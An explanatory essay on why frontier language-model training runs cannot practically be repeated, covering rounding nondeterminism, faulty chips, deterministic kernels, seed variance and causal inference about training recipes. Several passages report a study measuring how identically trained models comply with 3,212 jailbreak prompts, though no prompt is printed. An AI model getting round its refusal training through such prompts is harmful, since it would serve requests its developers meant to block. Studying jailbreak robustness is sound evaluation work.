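# Frontier AI training runs that cannot be repeated, and what this means for scientific method

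## What a training run is, and three senses in which it can be repeated

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, get their abilities from training, in which software repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the model predicts text well. A training run is one execution of this process, from the starting numbers to the finished model. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, carry out the full-size run once and build their products on the result, without training the model again to see whether it comes out the same. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write that developers now make design decisions "at a scale so large that models can only be trained once".

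That makes such a model hard to explain. Suppose a developer adds a large collection of mathematics, such as textbooks and worked problems, to its next model's training text, and the model does better than its predecessor on reasoning tests. To find out whether the added mathematics caused the improvement, a researcher in most laboratory sciences would repeat the experiment several times with and without it. Here there is only one new model with one score, and an older model that probably differed from it in many other ways.

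### How a run works

A language model is a very long mathematical formula whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At the start the weights are random and the model produces gibberish. Training then goes in steps. At each step the software takes a batch, a small portion of the training text cut into word-sized pieces (tokens), and has the model assign probabilities to what comes next. A number called the loss measures how badly the predictions missed. Calculus then gives the gradient, which is, for every weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The software nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version the update is

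wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ

where wₜ stands for the weights at step t, gₜ for the gradient from that step's batch, and η, the learning rate, for the size of the nudge. The optimizer, the part of the software that makes the update, usually keeps running averages of past gradients as well. Then comes the next batch. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step left behind, so a difference early in the run feeds into everything after it.

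Two parts of training, the starting weights and the order of the data, are random by design. A computer draws both from a generator that produces the same sequence of "random" numbers whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. The seed is part of the recipe, which is everything about a run that its developers can set, including the architecture (the shape of the formula), the data and their order, and settings such as the learning rate. The software also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually of the optimizer's running averages, from which a run can resume after a crash.

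Developers divide training into two phases. In pretraining, the longer phase, the model learns from an enormous general corpus. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) give a small academic example in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took models with a billion weights that another group had pretrained on 100 billion tokens. They trained each one to imitate example answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and then trained it on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. Commercial developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever earned a reward. Mathematics data can be used in either phase, so the claim that "mathematics data helped" means something different depending on the phase.

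### Why a frontier run happens once

The most obvious reason a frontier training run cannot be repeated is the amount of computation it takes. Ostrovsky estimates in the explainer *What you need to know about AI energy use* (updated July 2026) that a recent frontier run takes around 10²⁶ elementary calculations on hundreds of thousands of chips. If every person on Earth did one calculation per second, the same work would take about 400 million years.

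The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. Epoch calculated the cost in two ways, once by pricing the chip-hours at rental rates of about $2 each and once by adding the cost of electricity to the share of the hardware's value that the run used up. The two results agree, but both depend on the same count of chip-hours, which rests largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch describes as often vague. In an undated summary, Epoch lists Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ calculations, as the largest training run it knows of, though newer models may have used more.

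Time is also a constraint, since a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need more than three months of uninterrupted work to complete 246 million chip-hours. Stretching a run over several years on fewer chips would not be sensible, because hardware and algorithms improve in the meantime. Epoch AI uses those rates of improvement to estimate the longest run worth doing.

Frontier training runs could be repeated despite their price, and people who call them unrepeatable mostly mean that no one is willing to pay for a second run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final runs behind released models. A company with that budget could have done one of those runs twice. But the other 90% paid for things like scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research, which help make the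 next model better, while a second copy of a finished model would mostly show how much luck went into the first. Waiting for prices to fall does not help much. According to Epoch AI, the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 while training costs have grown 3.5-fold, which implies that a given amount of computation gets roughly 30% cheaper each year. A year after a run, repeating it would cost roughly 30% less, but frontier runs would by then use five times as much compute.

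Even a lab with enough money to repeat a run would not get an identical model. When chips split a long sum among themselves, they can add the numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and over many steps two runs diverge. Engineers also often intervene during a large run, lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint, so the original recipe is no longer the one that produced the model. Small research runs can go more smoothly. All 32 runs behind *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), a study of how a single training example affects a model, finished without a restart.

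### Exact, statistical and conceptual repeats

An exact repeat is a second run that gives the same weights as the first, bit for bit. Chang and colleagues had nearly everything needed for one. They took a released model with a billion weights and pretrained it twice more on their own chips, using the same code, data, seed and initial weights. They then gave the original and both reruns the same post-training and measured how often each resulting model complied with each of 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's training to refuse. When models shared a pretrained model and differed only in post-training seed, their compliance rates across the jailbreaks correlated at 0.985. Models from different pretraining seeds correlated at 0.814. The same-seed runs correlated at only 0.844, so repeating the seed closed only a small part of the gap. The two reruns used the same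 kind of chip and still correlated at only 0.851, so different hardware is not the main explanation.

If the weights had matched, that would have been very strong evidence that the released model came from the published code and data. An exact repeat checks whether a run was done as described. In the mathematics case, someone who followed the developer's account and got the same weights could be confident that the mathematics data was used in training. They would learn nothing new about whether that data helped, because an identical model gets an identical score.

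To measure how much of a result is due to chance, a researcher needs a statistical repeat, a second run of the same recipe that can produce a different result, usually because it has a new seed. Chang and colleagues used models pretrained on 25 corpora, with three seeds per corpus. They post-trained each pretrained model separately with two seeds, which produced six finished models per corpus, and calculated the average rate at which each finished model gave in to jailbreaks. In 23.4% of comparisons between one model from each of two corpora, the corpora ranked in the opposite order from their six-model averages. The standard error of a single model was 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the spread between corpora (3.5 points). With three pretrained models per corpus, the error fell to 1.99 points.

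Reasoning scores may vary more or less than refusals do, so the 23.4% does not carry over to the mathematics question, but the same difficulty applies. A developer with one model trained on mathematics and one trained without it cannot tell from their two scores how large a difference chance alone would produce. Repeated runs would show this, but developers can afford them only well below the frontier. Lovish Madaan and colleagues, whom Chang and colleagues cite, pretrained ten models with seven billion weights each that differed only in the seed for the starting weights. Each run took about 15,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took more than 16,000 times as many chip-hours as one of those runs, on faster chips.

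A conceptual repeat is looser. It tests the same general finding with a different run, often by another team using another recipe. Nobody expects the weights or scores to match. The best-known case is probably the scaling law. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the loss after pretraining follows a power law, falling smoothly as the model and its training data grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues also found a power law when they trained other models. Such repeats also show where a finding stops holding. König and colleagues list several later papers in which a scaling law held only as long as the mix of pretraining data stayed the same. For the mathematics question, a conceptual repeat would be a second laboratory that adds its own mathematics data to its own model and sees reasoning improve. That would strengthen the case that mathematics data helps in general, but the first laboratory's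 gains might still have come from something else.

It is easy to use one kind of repeat where another is needed. If an auditor reruns a recipe with a new seed and gets a different model, this doesn't show that the developer lied, because runs of the same recipe differ anyway. A developer whose run came out well by luck could repeat it exactly and get the same lucky result. If the second laboratory finds no benefit from mathematics data, the cause could be its data, its model, its tests or chance, and a single conceptual repeat does little to distinguish these.

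### The recipe effect and the run-specific cause

The question "Did adding mathematics data make this model better at reasoning?" is also ambiguous, because it can be about mathematics data in general or about this model in particular.

Taken the first way, it concerns an average. König and colleagues define that average in the language of potential outcomes, a framework from statistics in which every case has one outcome for each treatment it might receive, although only one of them ever happens. Their "recipe-specific treatment effect", the recipe effect for short, is

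τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

The letter ψ (psi) is the recipe before anyone changes it. The treatment a is the change, here adding mathematics data, and ∅ means no change. The outcome y is the result the researcher cares about, here the score on a reasoning test, so y(a) is the score with the added data and y(∅) is the score without it. E is the expectation, the average over the ways the run could turn out, and "| ψ" means "given the recipe ψ". The effect τ (tau) is therefore the average score with the added data minus the average score without it.

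König and colleagues count random seeds as part of ψ, so the average runs only over E, the factors nobody controls, such as rounding on the chips. But their ideal experiment is to train many models with the change and many without it and compare the averages, and a researcher who did this would normally vary the seed as well. Hardly anyone wants to know whether mathematics helps under one particular seed, so a useful definition of the recipe effect averages over seeds too.

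The treatment must also be defined precisely. A developer that adds mathematics to the training data must either make the run longer or leave out other data. Adding mathematics to the existing data and replacing some of the web pages with mathematics are different treatments, and each has its own τ.

In an invented example, a developer can afford eight runs, four seeds with the mathematics and the same four without. Without it, the models score 58, 62, 60 and 60. With it, they score 64, 61, 65 and 62. The averages are 60 and 63, so the estimated recipe effect is 3 points. If the developer had trained only the first pair, it would have reported a gain of 6 points, and if it had trained only the second, a loss of 1.

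On the other reading, the question is about the run-specific cause, or what made this particular model turn out as it did. The quantity of interest is y(a) − y(∅) for a single run, with no averaging. A developer who trained with the mathematics has seen y(a) but will never see y(∅), the score that the same run would have reached without it. Medicine has the same problem. A trial can show that a drug lowers blood pressure on average without showing whether it had any effect on a given patient. The average effect is sure to match the effect on each patient only if the drug affects everyone equally, and König and colleagues state the equivalent condition for the documents inside a single training run.

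It is not clear what "the same training run without the mathematics" would be, because removing the mathematics also changes which texts share a batch and when the model sees them. If two runs of the same recipe can end with different scores, there is also no single y(∅) to compare with, only a range of scores the run might have reached. Chang and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to trace a model's pattern of refusals to either its starting weights or its data order, both of which are set by the seed. They trained one run that shared only the original's starting weights and another that shared only its data order. Compared with pairs of runs that shared neither, each kind of sharing changed the correlation by −0.001, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.006. For one recipe at one size, the pattern seems to have come from the run as a whole, with no measurable part explained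 by the starting weights or the data order alone.

So a developer can be right about the average effect of a training recipe but wrong about its effect on a particular model. Adding mathematics data might raise reasoning scores by 3 points on average and have done nothing for the model the developer sells. Or the average effect might be zero because gains under some seeds cancel losses under others, and this model might be one of those that gained.

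Nobody will do the eight runs for a frontier model, so the claim about mathematics leaves three questions open. The first is what other evidence could support a causal claim, whether about the recipe or about the one model that exists. The second is whether the training data included the mathematics at all and the run otherwise went as the developer describes, which outsiders such as auditors and regulators must establish first. The third, which is older and more philosophical, is whether a run counts as an experiment if it has no comparison and its makers adjusted it as they watched, or whether it is closer to building a bridge.

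## Why two identical runs diverge, and what deterministic training can fix

Rounding is the usual reason a rerun with the same seed ends with different weights, as Chang and colleagues' reruns did. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

### Sums that depend on order

Much of modern training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Up to 256, that is enough for every whole number. Between 256 and 512 it is enough only for every second one, so 257 does not exist in bfloat16 and the chip has to round it. It lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties gives 256. So

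(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

If the chip adds the two 1s to 256 one at a time, the total stays at 256 because each 1 is lost to rounding. Adding the 1s together first gives 2, which is large enough to bring the total to 258.

Chips usually keep the running totals of long sums in a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, which makes the errors much smaller but does not eliminate them. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸, which comes to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, while 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ comes to 10⁻⁶. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, includes a short program that shuffles eight numbers whose true sum is zero and adds them up. Over 10,000 repetitions, it produced 102 different totals.

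### Where the order changes

A chip such as Nvidia's H100 has more than a hundred cores working at once. When several cores contribute to the same total, they often combine their results using atomic adds, where each core adds its part as soon as it finishes. No part is lost, but the order of the additions depends on when each core finishes, which can vary between runs.

Each training step has a forward pass, which produces the model's predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the forward pass of a language model usually contains no atomic adds. The backward pass often contains them, mainly in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. Qiang and colleagues repeated an identical backward pass ten times. The largest deviation in the gradient averaged 0.00024 or 0.00049 with atomic adds, depending on the type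 of attention, and was exactly zero when the additions ran in a fixed order.

Such deviations can't always be treated as ordinary bell-shaped noise. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues repeated sums of a million numbers many thousands of times. The spread of the results depended on the numbers and on the type of chip, and the distribution was not bell-shaped when the program relied on atomic adds alone.

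Numbers are also added between chips. Each chip computes the gradient for its share of the batch, and the cluster then adds these gradients over the network. How it groups them depends on the communication method and the number of chips, so a run that loses machines and continues with fewer will add the numbers differently from then on. Splitting a single layer across a different number of chips also changes the result. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses this problem by using one fixed, tree-shaped order of addition within and across chips.

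The software also chooses between kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Libraries contain many kernels for the same operation and select one according to the shape of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed, although each calculation gave the same answer every time it was repeated. Some training software instead times several kernels and picks the fastest, so the choice can change between runs. A different type of chip may need different kernels. For models already in use, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical outputs as long as the chip model, software, number format and division of layers among chips all stayed the same.

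### Reinforcement learning and faulty chips

In pretraining, batches normally keep the same shape, so a developer can keep the choice of kernels constant. Reinforcement learning is harder to control because the model learns from answers it writes itself. The software generates many answers at once, and the batch shrinks and grows as some finish before others, so timing affects rounding. This usually has no visible effect, but when two possible next tokens have almost the same probability, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer.

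Thinking Machines Lab ran the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. The software always chose the most probable token, but the model still produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Longer answers offer more chances for this to happen. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested a seven-billion-weight reasoning model on problems from a mathematics competition, using 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the combinations was about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Reinforcement learning uses the rewards for answers like these to update the weights, so a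 change in timing can alter what the model learns. If a system trains on answers as soon as they are ready, timing also determines which answers go into which training step.

Hardware faults can make two runs diverge even when both add numbers in the same order. In silent data corruption, a defective chip produces a wrong number without raising an error. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 faulty machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, fixing the order of operations so that only the faults could cause a difference. Within a single step, the faults changed the gradient by at most about 5% of its size. The pretraining loss stayed similar, but the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine. When the researchers fine-tuned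 models on narrower tasks, most faulty machines gave results close to the healthy ones. On some, the loss suddenly jumped, and in a few cases the faults ruined the weights.

Such faults occur regularly in large runs. Ma and colleagues report that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of pretraining Llama 3 to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while it trained Gemini. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes some errors that fade as training continues and others that bias later updates and leave lasting damage. A finished model may therefore carry the effects of a fault that nobody noticed, and a rerun on healthy chips would not reproduce them. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) had some success, on models of up to 1.3 billion weights, with software that flags suspicious updates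 and recomputes the latest step.

### How a rounding difference grows

Rounding errors stay harmless in most computing, but training can amplify them from one step to the next. Suppose two runs differ by a small amount δ in a single weight. Under the simplest update rule, one step changes that difference to approximately

δₜ₊₁ ≈ (1 − ηh) δₜ

where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight changes. In a valley of the loss h is positive and, unless the learning rate is too high, the two runs move closer together. On a ridge h is negative and they move apart. With η = 0.1 and h = −1, the difference grows by 10% per step, so a difference of 10⁻¹⁰ would reach 1 after about 240 steps.

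Real networks have many weights and a curvature that keeps changing, so researchers have had to study how runs diverge by experiment. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image-recognition network with every source of randomness fixed, then retrained it after changing one starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows. The two runs' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training images, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training they were nearly equal, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

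The networks' final scores were similar, but their predictions differed more. When the researchers trained 100 such networks, each with a different one-bit change, pairs of them disagreed on 10.6% of the test images. Pairs disagreed on 10.7% when the starting weights, the data order and everything else varied too. A one-bit change altered none of the linear models' predictions on the test images, in line with the formula, since their loss has no ridges.

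*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) examines when during training a disturbance matters. The researchers trained a small image network up to a chosen point, copied it, and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then trained both networks on the same batches, with no other randomness. To compare the finished networks, they mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured how much the loss rose in between. A large rise, which they call a barrier, means the two networks have settled in separate valleys of the loss.

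Changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through. Halfway through, it took a disturbance about a tenth as large as the random starting weights to produce a barrier. Rearranging the neurons to match did not lower the barrier, so it is unlikely that the two networks had learned the same thing with their neurons in a different order. If the formula above held with a constant curvature, the distance between the runs would have grown exponentially. It did not, so the formula explains why runs can separate but does not predict how fast.

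The two studies seem to disagree about how long the sensitive period lasts, but both can be right if early disturbances largely determine which valley a network ends up in and later ones still move it around inside that valley. Summers and Dinneen kept 100 runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data before introducing randomness, and the final accuracies still varied nearly as much as if it had been there from the start. They left the randomness on until the end, while Kwok and colleagues made one change and then removed all other differences. The studies also measured different things, and two networks in the same valley can still give different answers to individual examples.

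Evidence on language models is thinner. Summers and Dinneen found that one-bit changes had the same effect in a small language model. Kwok and colleagues disturbed the fine-tuning of two pretrained language models, BERT and OLMo. Pretrained models were generally much less sensitive than networks with random weights, but on some tasks more pretraining made the language models more sensitive. Neither study pretrained anything close to a frontier model. But in a large run without special precautions, rounding differences enter from the first backward pass, and the small networks were most easily disturbed early in training. A developer who repeated such a run should therefore expect different weights, although how much the model's behaviour would differ cannot be inferred from this alone.

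### Deterministic training and its price

An engineer could object that none of this makes a run unrepeatable, because programmers can make software add numbers in the same order every time. On this view, nondeterminism is an engineering choice that developers make to speed up training.

Thinking Machines Lab supports this view by correcting a common explanation, which it calls "concurrency + floating point". On that explanation, many cores work at once and finish in an unpredictable order, which changes how the sums are rounded. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a chip with plenty of both concurrency and rounding, and the results matched to the last bit. A finished model's forward pass also gives the same output whenever the server handles exactly the same set of requests. But other users' traffic changes the batch size, which changes the order of the sums. The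 company therefore wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order however many other requests there are. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The correction applies to models in use, but in training the older explanation still fits the backward pass of attention wherever it uses atomic adds.

Reinforcement learning gives developers another reason to want matching bits. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the weights often compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed when nothing corrected for this mismatch, but went smoothly when the two programs matched exactly or when a standard statistical correction was applied. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports a training run that stayed stable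 when the programs matched and collapsed when they didn't. It also reports replaying the generated answers bit for bit, even when the batches were different, for models of up to 70 billion weights.

*FoldAttention* (2026) demonstrates deterministic pretraining at small scale. Three runs from scratch with new attention kernels produced bit-identical weights after 2,000 steps, or about 32 million tokens.

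The Chinese company DeepSeek claims determinism on a far larger scale. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic, batch-invariant kernels for pretraining, post-training and use, "with minimal performance overhead". In the backward pass of attention, each core writes to its own area of memory, and the software then adds the contents in a fixed order. In layers that send each token to only a few specialised parts of the model, several chips may write to the same memory at once, so the software settles the order of the tokens beforehand. DeepSeek wanted determinism mainly to find bugs and trace sudden jumps in the loss. Its claim is about kernels, and repeating the whole run would also require the same arrangement of chips, the same software versions and a record of everything the engineers changed.

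The same architecture has proved hard to train deterministically elsewhere. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the chipmaker's Primus training software, describes a single switch that fixes the communication method, forbids atomic adds in its main matrix library and stops the software from choosing kernels by speed. The switch does not cover the kernels that AMD wrote for DeepSeek-V4. When AMD ran an eight-layer version of the model twice, two groups of these kernels made the results differ, both in the backward pass. One group handles the model's extra connections between layers, and the other is the fast version of attention, which uses atomic adds.

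AMD found a configuration that gave matching results, but it relies on a slower form of attention that needs too much memory for long texts. AMD calls it "a correctness harness, not a training recipe". The test was also fairly weak because it compared only the two runs' loss values, which can match even when the weights differ. DeepSeek reports deterministic kernels for the same architecture, so the obstacle seems to be AMD's current software rather than the model's design.

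The main drawback of determinism is lost speed. The table gives published figures, though the one for the SGLang serving software is second-hand, from *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

| What became deterministic | Published cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Image networks using Nvidia's cuDNN library | about 15% slower | Summers and Dinneen |
| Backward pass of attention, FlashAttention-3 | up to 37.9% less work per second | Qiang and colleagues |
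| Backward pass of attention, FlashAttention-3 and -4 | 24% and 19% more time | *FoldAttention* |
| A whole training step of a model with a billion weights, using new kernels | within 0.5% of normal speed | *FoldAttention* |
| Answering 1,000 requests with a model of eight billion weights | 55 seconds instead of 26; 42 after improvements | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Answering requests with SGLang | about 34% | *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* |
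| Answering requests with newer kernels, models up to 70 billion weights | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token | Xin and colleagues |

Determinism slows a whole training run less than the large figures for attention suggest, because the backward pass of attention is only one part of each step. Qiang and colleagues write that fixing the order in the other main operations usually adds little overhead. By scheduling the work better, they made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times faster, which sped up whole layers by about 5% on average. They describe deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, and some of them work at ByteDance, which trains large models.

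None of the figures comes from a complete frontier run. Epoch AI estimated the cost of Grok 4's training run at $490 million. If cost rises in proportion to time, a 5% slowdown on a similar run would add about $25 million and a 0.5% slowdown about $2.5 million, both far less than the cost of a second run.

The engineer's objection is therefore largely right about rounding, and even differences between machines can be fixed. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes RepDL, software that controls both rounding and order so that training gives the same bits on different machines. It also describes a more drastic method, which uses 2,098 bits for the running total so that a computer can add 64-bit numbers exactly and round only once at the end. The order of addition then no longer matters. However, no choice of kernel can prevent a defective chip from producing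 a wrong number.

### What an exact repeat leaves open

Deterministic training helps engineers find out what happened in a run. If the loss suddenly jumps, engineers can go back to an earlier checkpoint, replay the same steps and get the same jump, then change one thing at a time until it disappears. Determinism also exposes faulty chips. The cloud provider that worked with Ma and colleagues runs a small training job with a known correct result on its machines, so any difference points to a fault. When training is deterministic, an auditor can check whether two sets of weights are identical, without having to decide how much rounding error to tolerate.

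It also makes the question about one particular model more precise. With deterministic training, there is a single score that the model would have reached without the added mathematics data, provided that the developer specifies exactly what replaces the mathematics and keeps the seed and hardware set-up the same. The run-specific effect for seed s is then

d(s) = y(a, s) − y(∅, s)

where y(a, s) is the score with the mathematics and y(∅, s) the score without it.

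Even this difference mixes the value of the mathematics data with luck. Removing the data changes the weights from the first affected step onwards, and that disturbance might account for part of the difference in scores. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to send Kwok and colleagues' networks into separate valleys of the loss landscape. Summers and Dinneen's one-bit changes carried no useful information, yet final accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points.

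Running the same pair of models again would not show how much of the gain came from the seed. In the invented example of eight runs, a developer with deterministic training could repeat the first pair a hundred times and find a gain of 6 points every time. The identical results would show only that the computers were working consistently. To learn that the average gain was only 3 points, the developer would have to train with the other seeds.

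## What changes when small models are trained again from the start

Researchers have often retrained language models with different random seeds, but only models far smaller than frontier models. In most of these experiments, the loss and average test scores are similar across runs. The runs differ more in which questions the model answers correctly, which requests it refuses and, in some cases, whether it acquires an ability at all.

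*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes training as underspecified when the data and the loss don't determine which of many equally accurate models it will produce. Models that differed only in their random seed reached nearly the same accuracy but differed in their individual predictions and on measures of bias. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provided 25 versions of BERT, an early Google language model, each pretrained with a different seed. According to a review of research on such collections by Chang and colleagues, changing the pretraining seed affected BERT's answers on specific tasks less than changing the fine-tuning seed did, but it did shift the measures of bias.

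### Loss and average scores

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All 50 runs used the same 300-billion-token collection of English text, and the seed changed both the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. On multiple-choice tests, models of the same size mostly scored alike. Part of that agreement means little, because on four of the eight tests no model did better than guessing. On the other four, only two of the 50 finished models ended up more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both had 410 million weights, and in both runs the loss had suddenly jumped during training.

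*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports on ten models with seven billion weights each, the largest in any of these studies. All ten were trained on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights varied. The table gives some of the paper's results at the end of training, with a last column added that is calculated from them. If scores follow a bell curve, two single runs of the same recipe will differ by more than the amount in that column in one comparison out of 20.

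| Test | Questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Difference that chance exceeds 1 time in 20 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 | 4.9 |
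| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 | 5.7 |

A developer who trained one such model with extra mathematics and one without would therefore need a gain of about 1.4 points on GSM8K to make chance an unlikely explanation. These models solved hardly any of the problems, so the figure may not hold for models that solve most of them. But it shows why a small gain on HellaSwag can be convincing when a much larger one on HumanEval is not.

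The error bars that developers publish with a score usually leave out this kind of chance. They show how the score might change with different test questions, which a developer can calculate from a single model. Madaan and colleagues point out that the variation across seeds was generally well below the 95% interval calculated this way, but they were comparing one standard deviation with an interval that extends about two standard deviations to each side. When both are expressed as standard deviations, the variation across seeds was larger on five of their 14 tests, including the mathematics test MATH.

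Scores varied less across seeds, relative to their average, when the models were graded by the probabilities they gave to answers instead of by counting right and wrong answers. The average score divided by its standard deviation rose from 7 to 124 on HumanEval and from 8 to 15 on GSM8K. A high ratio doesn't show that the models have the ability being tested, because a model that only guesses still has an average well above zero. The ratio was 348 on the standard version of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which these models were close to guessing.

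*Physics of Language Models* (2025) found average scores less stable. It reports eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on several tests varied greatly with the seed, even when the data order stayed the same. HellaSwag was again one of the steadier measures, as was the model's ability to predict Wikipedia text. The paper adds that good text prediction is an unreliable sign of what a model can do.

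For the mathematics question, how much the difference between two recipes varies matters more than how much a single score varies. Two studies from 2026 measured such a difference for pre-pretraining, in which a model learns from artificial languages, such as strings of matched brackets, before it learns from ordinary text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used three seeds with pre-pretraining and three without. The average scores without it were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and one bracket language added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a grammar test called BLiMP, though, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9.

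*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) ran every set-up three times, in several natural languages. In some set-ups with models of 154 million weights, pre-pretraining helped in one run and hurt in another. For English, pre-pretraining on most of the artificial languages helped in all three runs.

### Individual answers and rare words

Two models can both score 60% on a test without getting the same 60% right. van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers question by question using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

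κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Between models of the same size, κ settled at around 0.5. If both models spread their answers evenly over four options, they would agree 25% of the time by chance, and a κ of 0.5 would mean they agreed 62.5% of the time. Early in training κ had been higher, at about 0.7, and the researchers think this was because all the models began with the same wrong answers.

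Scores on two tests of gender bias also varied widely between seeds. The researchers blame the tests, which they consider too small or badly written to be reliable. Every model was given the same questions, so the different scores do reflect different answers, but those answers may not be a good measure of how biased a model is in general.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked at the models' predictions directly. They took five of the PolyPythias runs at each size and measured how far apart two models' probabilities for the next token were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

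KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

The sum runs over every token s that could come next, p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two models give it, and the result is zero when the models agree completely. The models first grew more alike as they learned how common each word is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they grew apart while learning to use context. Their loss still fell during this period, so they were getting better at predicting text, but in different ways. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike, while the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started.

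By the end of training, the models agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare words they differed more than they had before training. A loss averaged over ordinary text can hide this, because common words dominate the average.

### Which requests a model refuses

Chang and colleagues tested how 150 models respond to jailbreak prompts. The models were built on 75 pretraining runs from 25 data recipes, and all received the same safety training. The researchers collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 prompts, and another model labelled each response as a refusal or not. This gave each model a refusal rate for every prompt. The researchers then calculated how strongly these rates correlated between each pair of models, after correcting for the noise from using only 20 responses per prompt.

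Averaged over all 25 recipes, the correlations were close to those already given for a single recipe: 0.984 for two models built on the same pretraining run, 0.811 for two that shared only the recipe, and 0.779 for two that shared neither. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation 5.4 times as much as sharing a data recipe did. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the seed.

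Some of the 0.811 correlation arises because certain prompts are hard or easy for every model. One subset combined 300 harmful requests with 91 standard templates, so the researchers could estimate how hard each request and each template was for a given model and subtract both. The remainders correlated at 0.946 between models from the same pretraining run, but at only 0.421 between models from different runs of the same recipe. From a model's rates, the researchers could identify which of the 75 pretraining runs it came from every time, and with just 50 randomly chosen prompts they succeeded in 98% of attempts.

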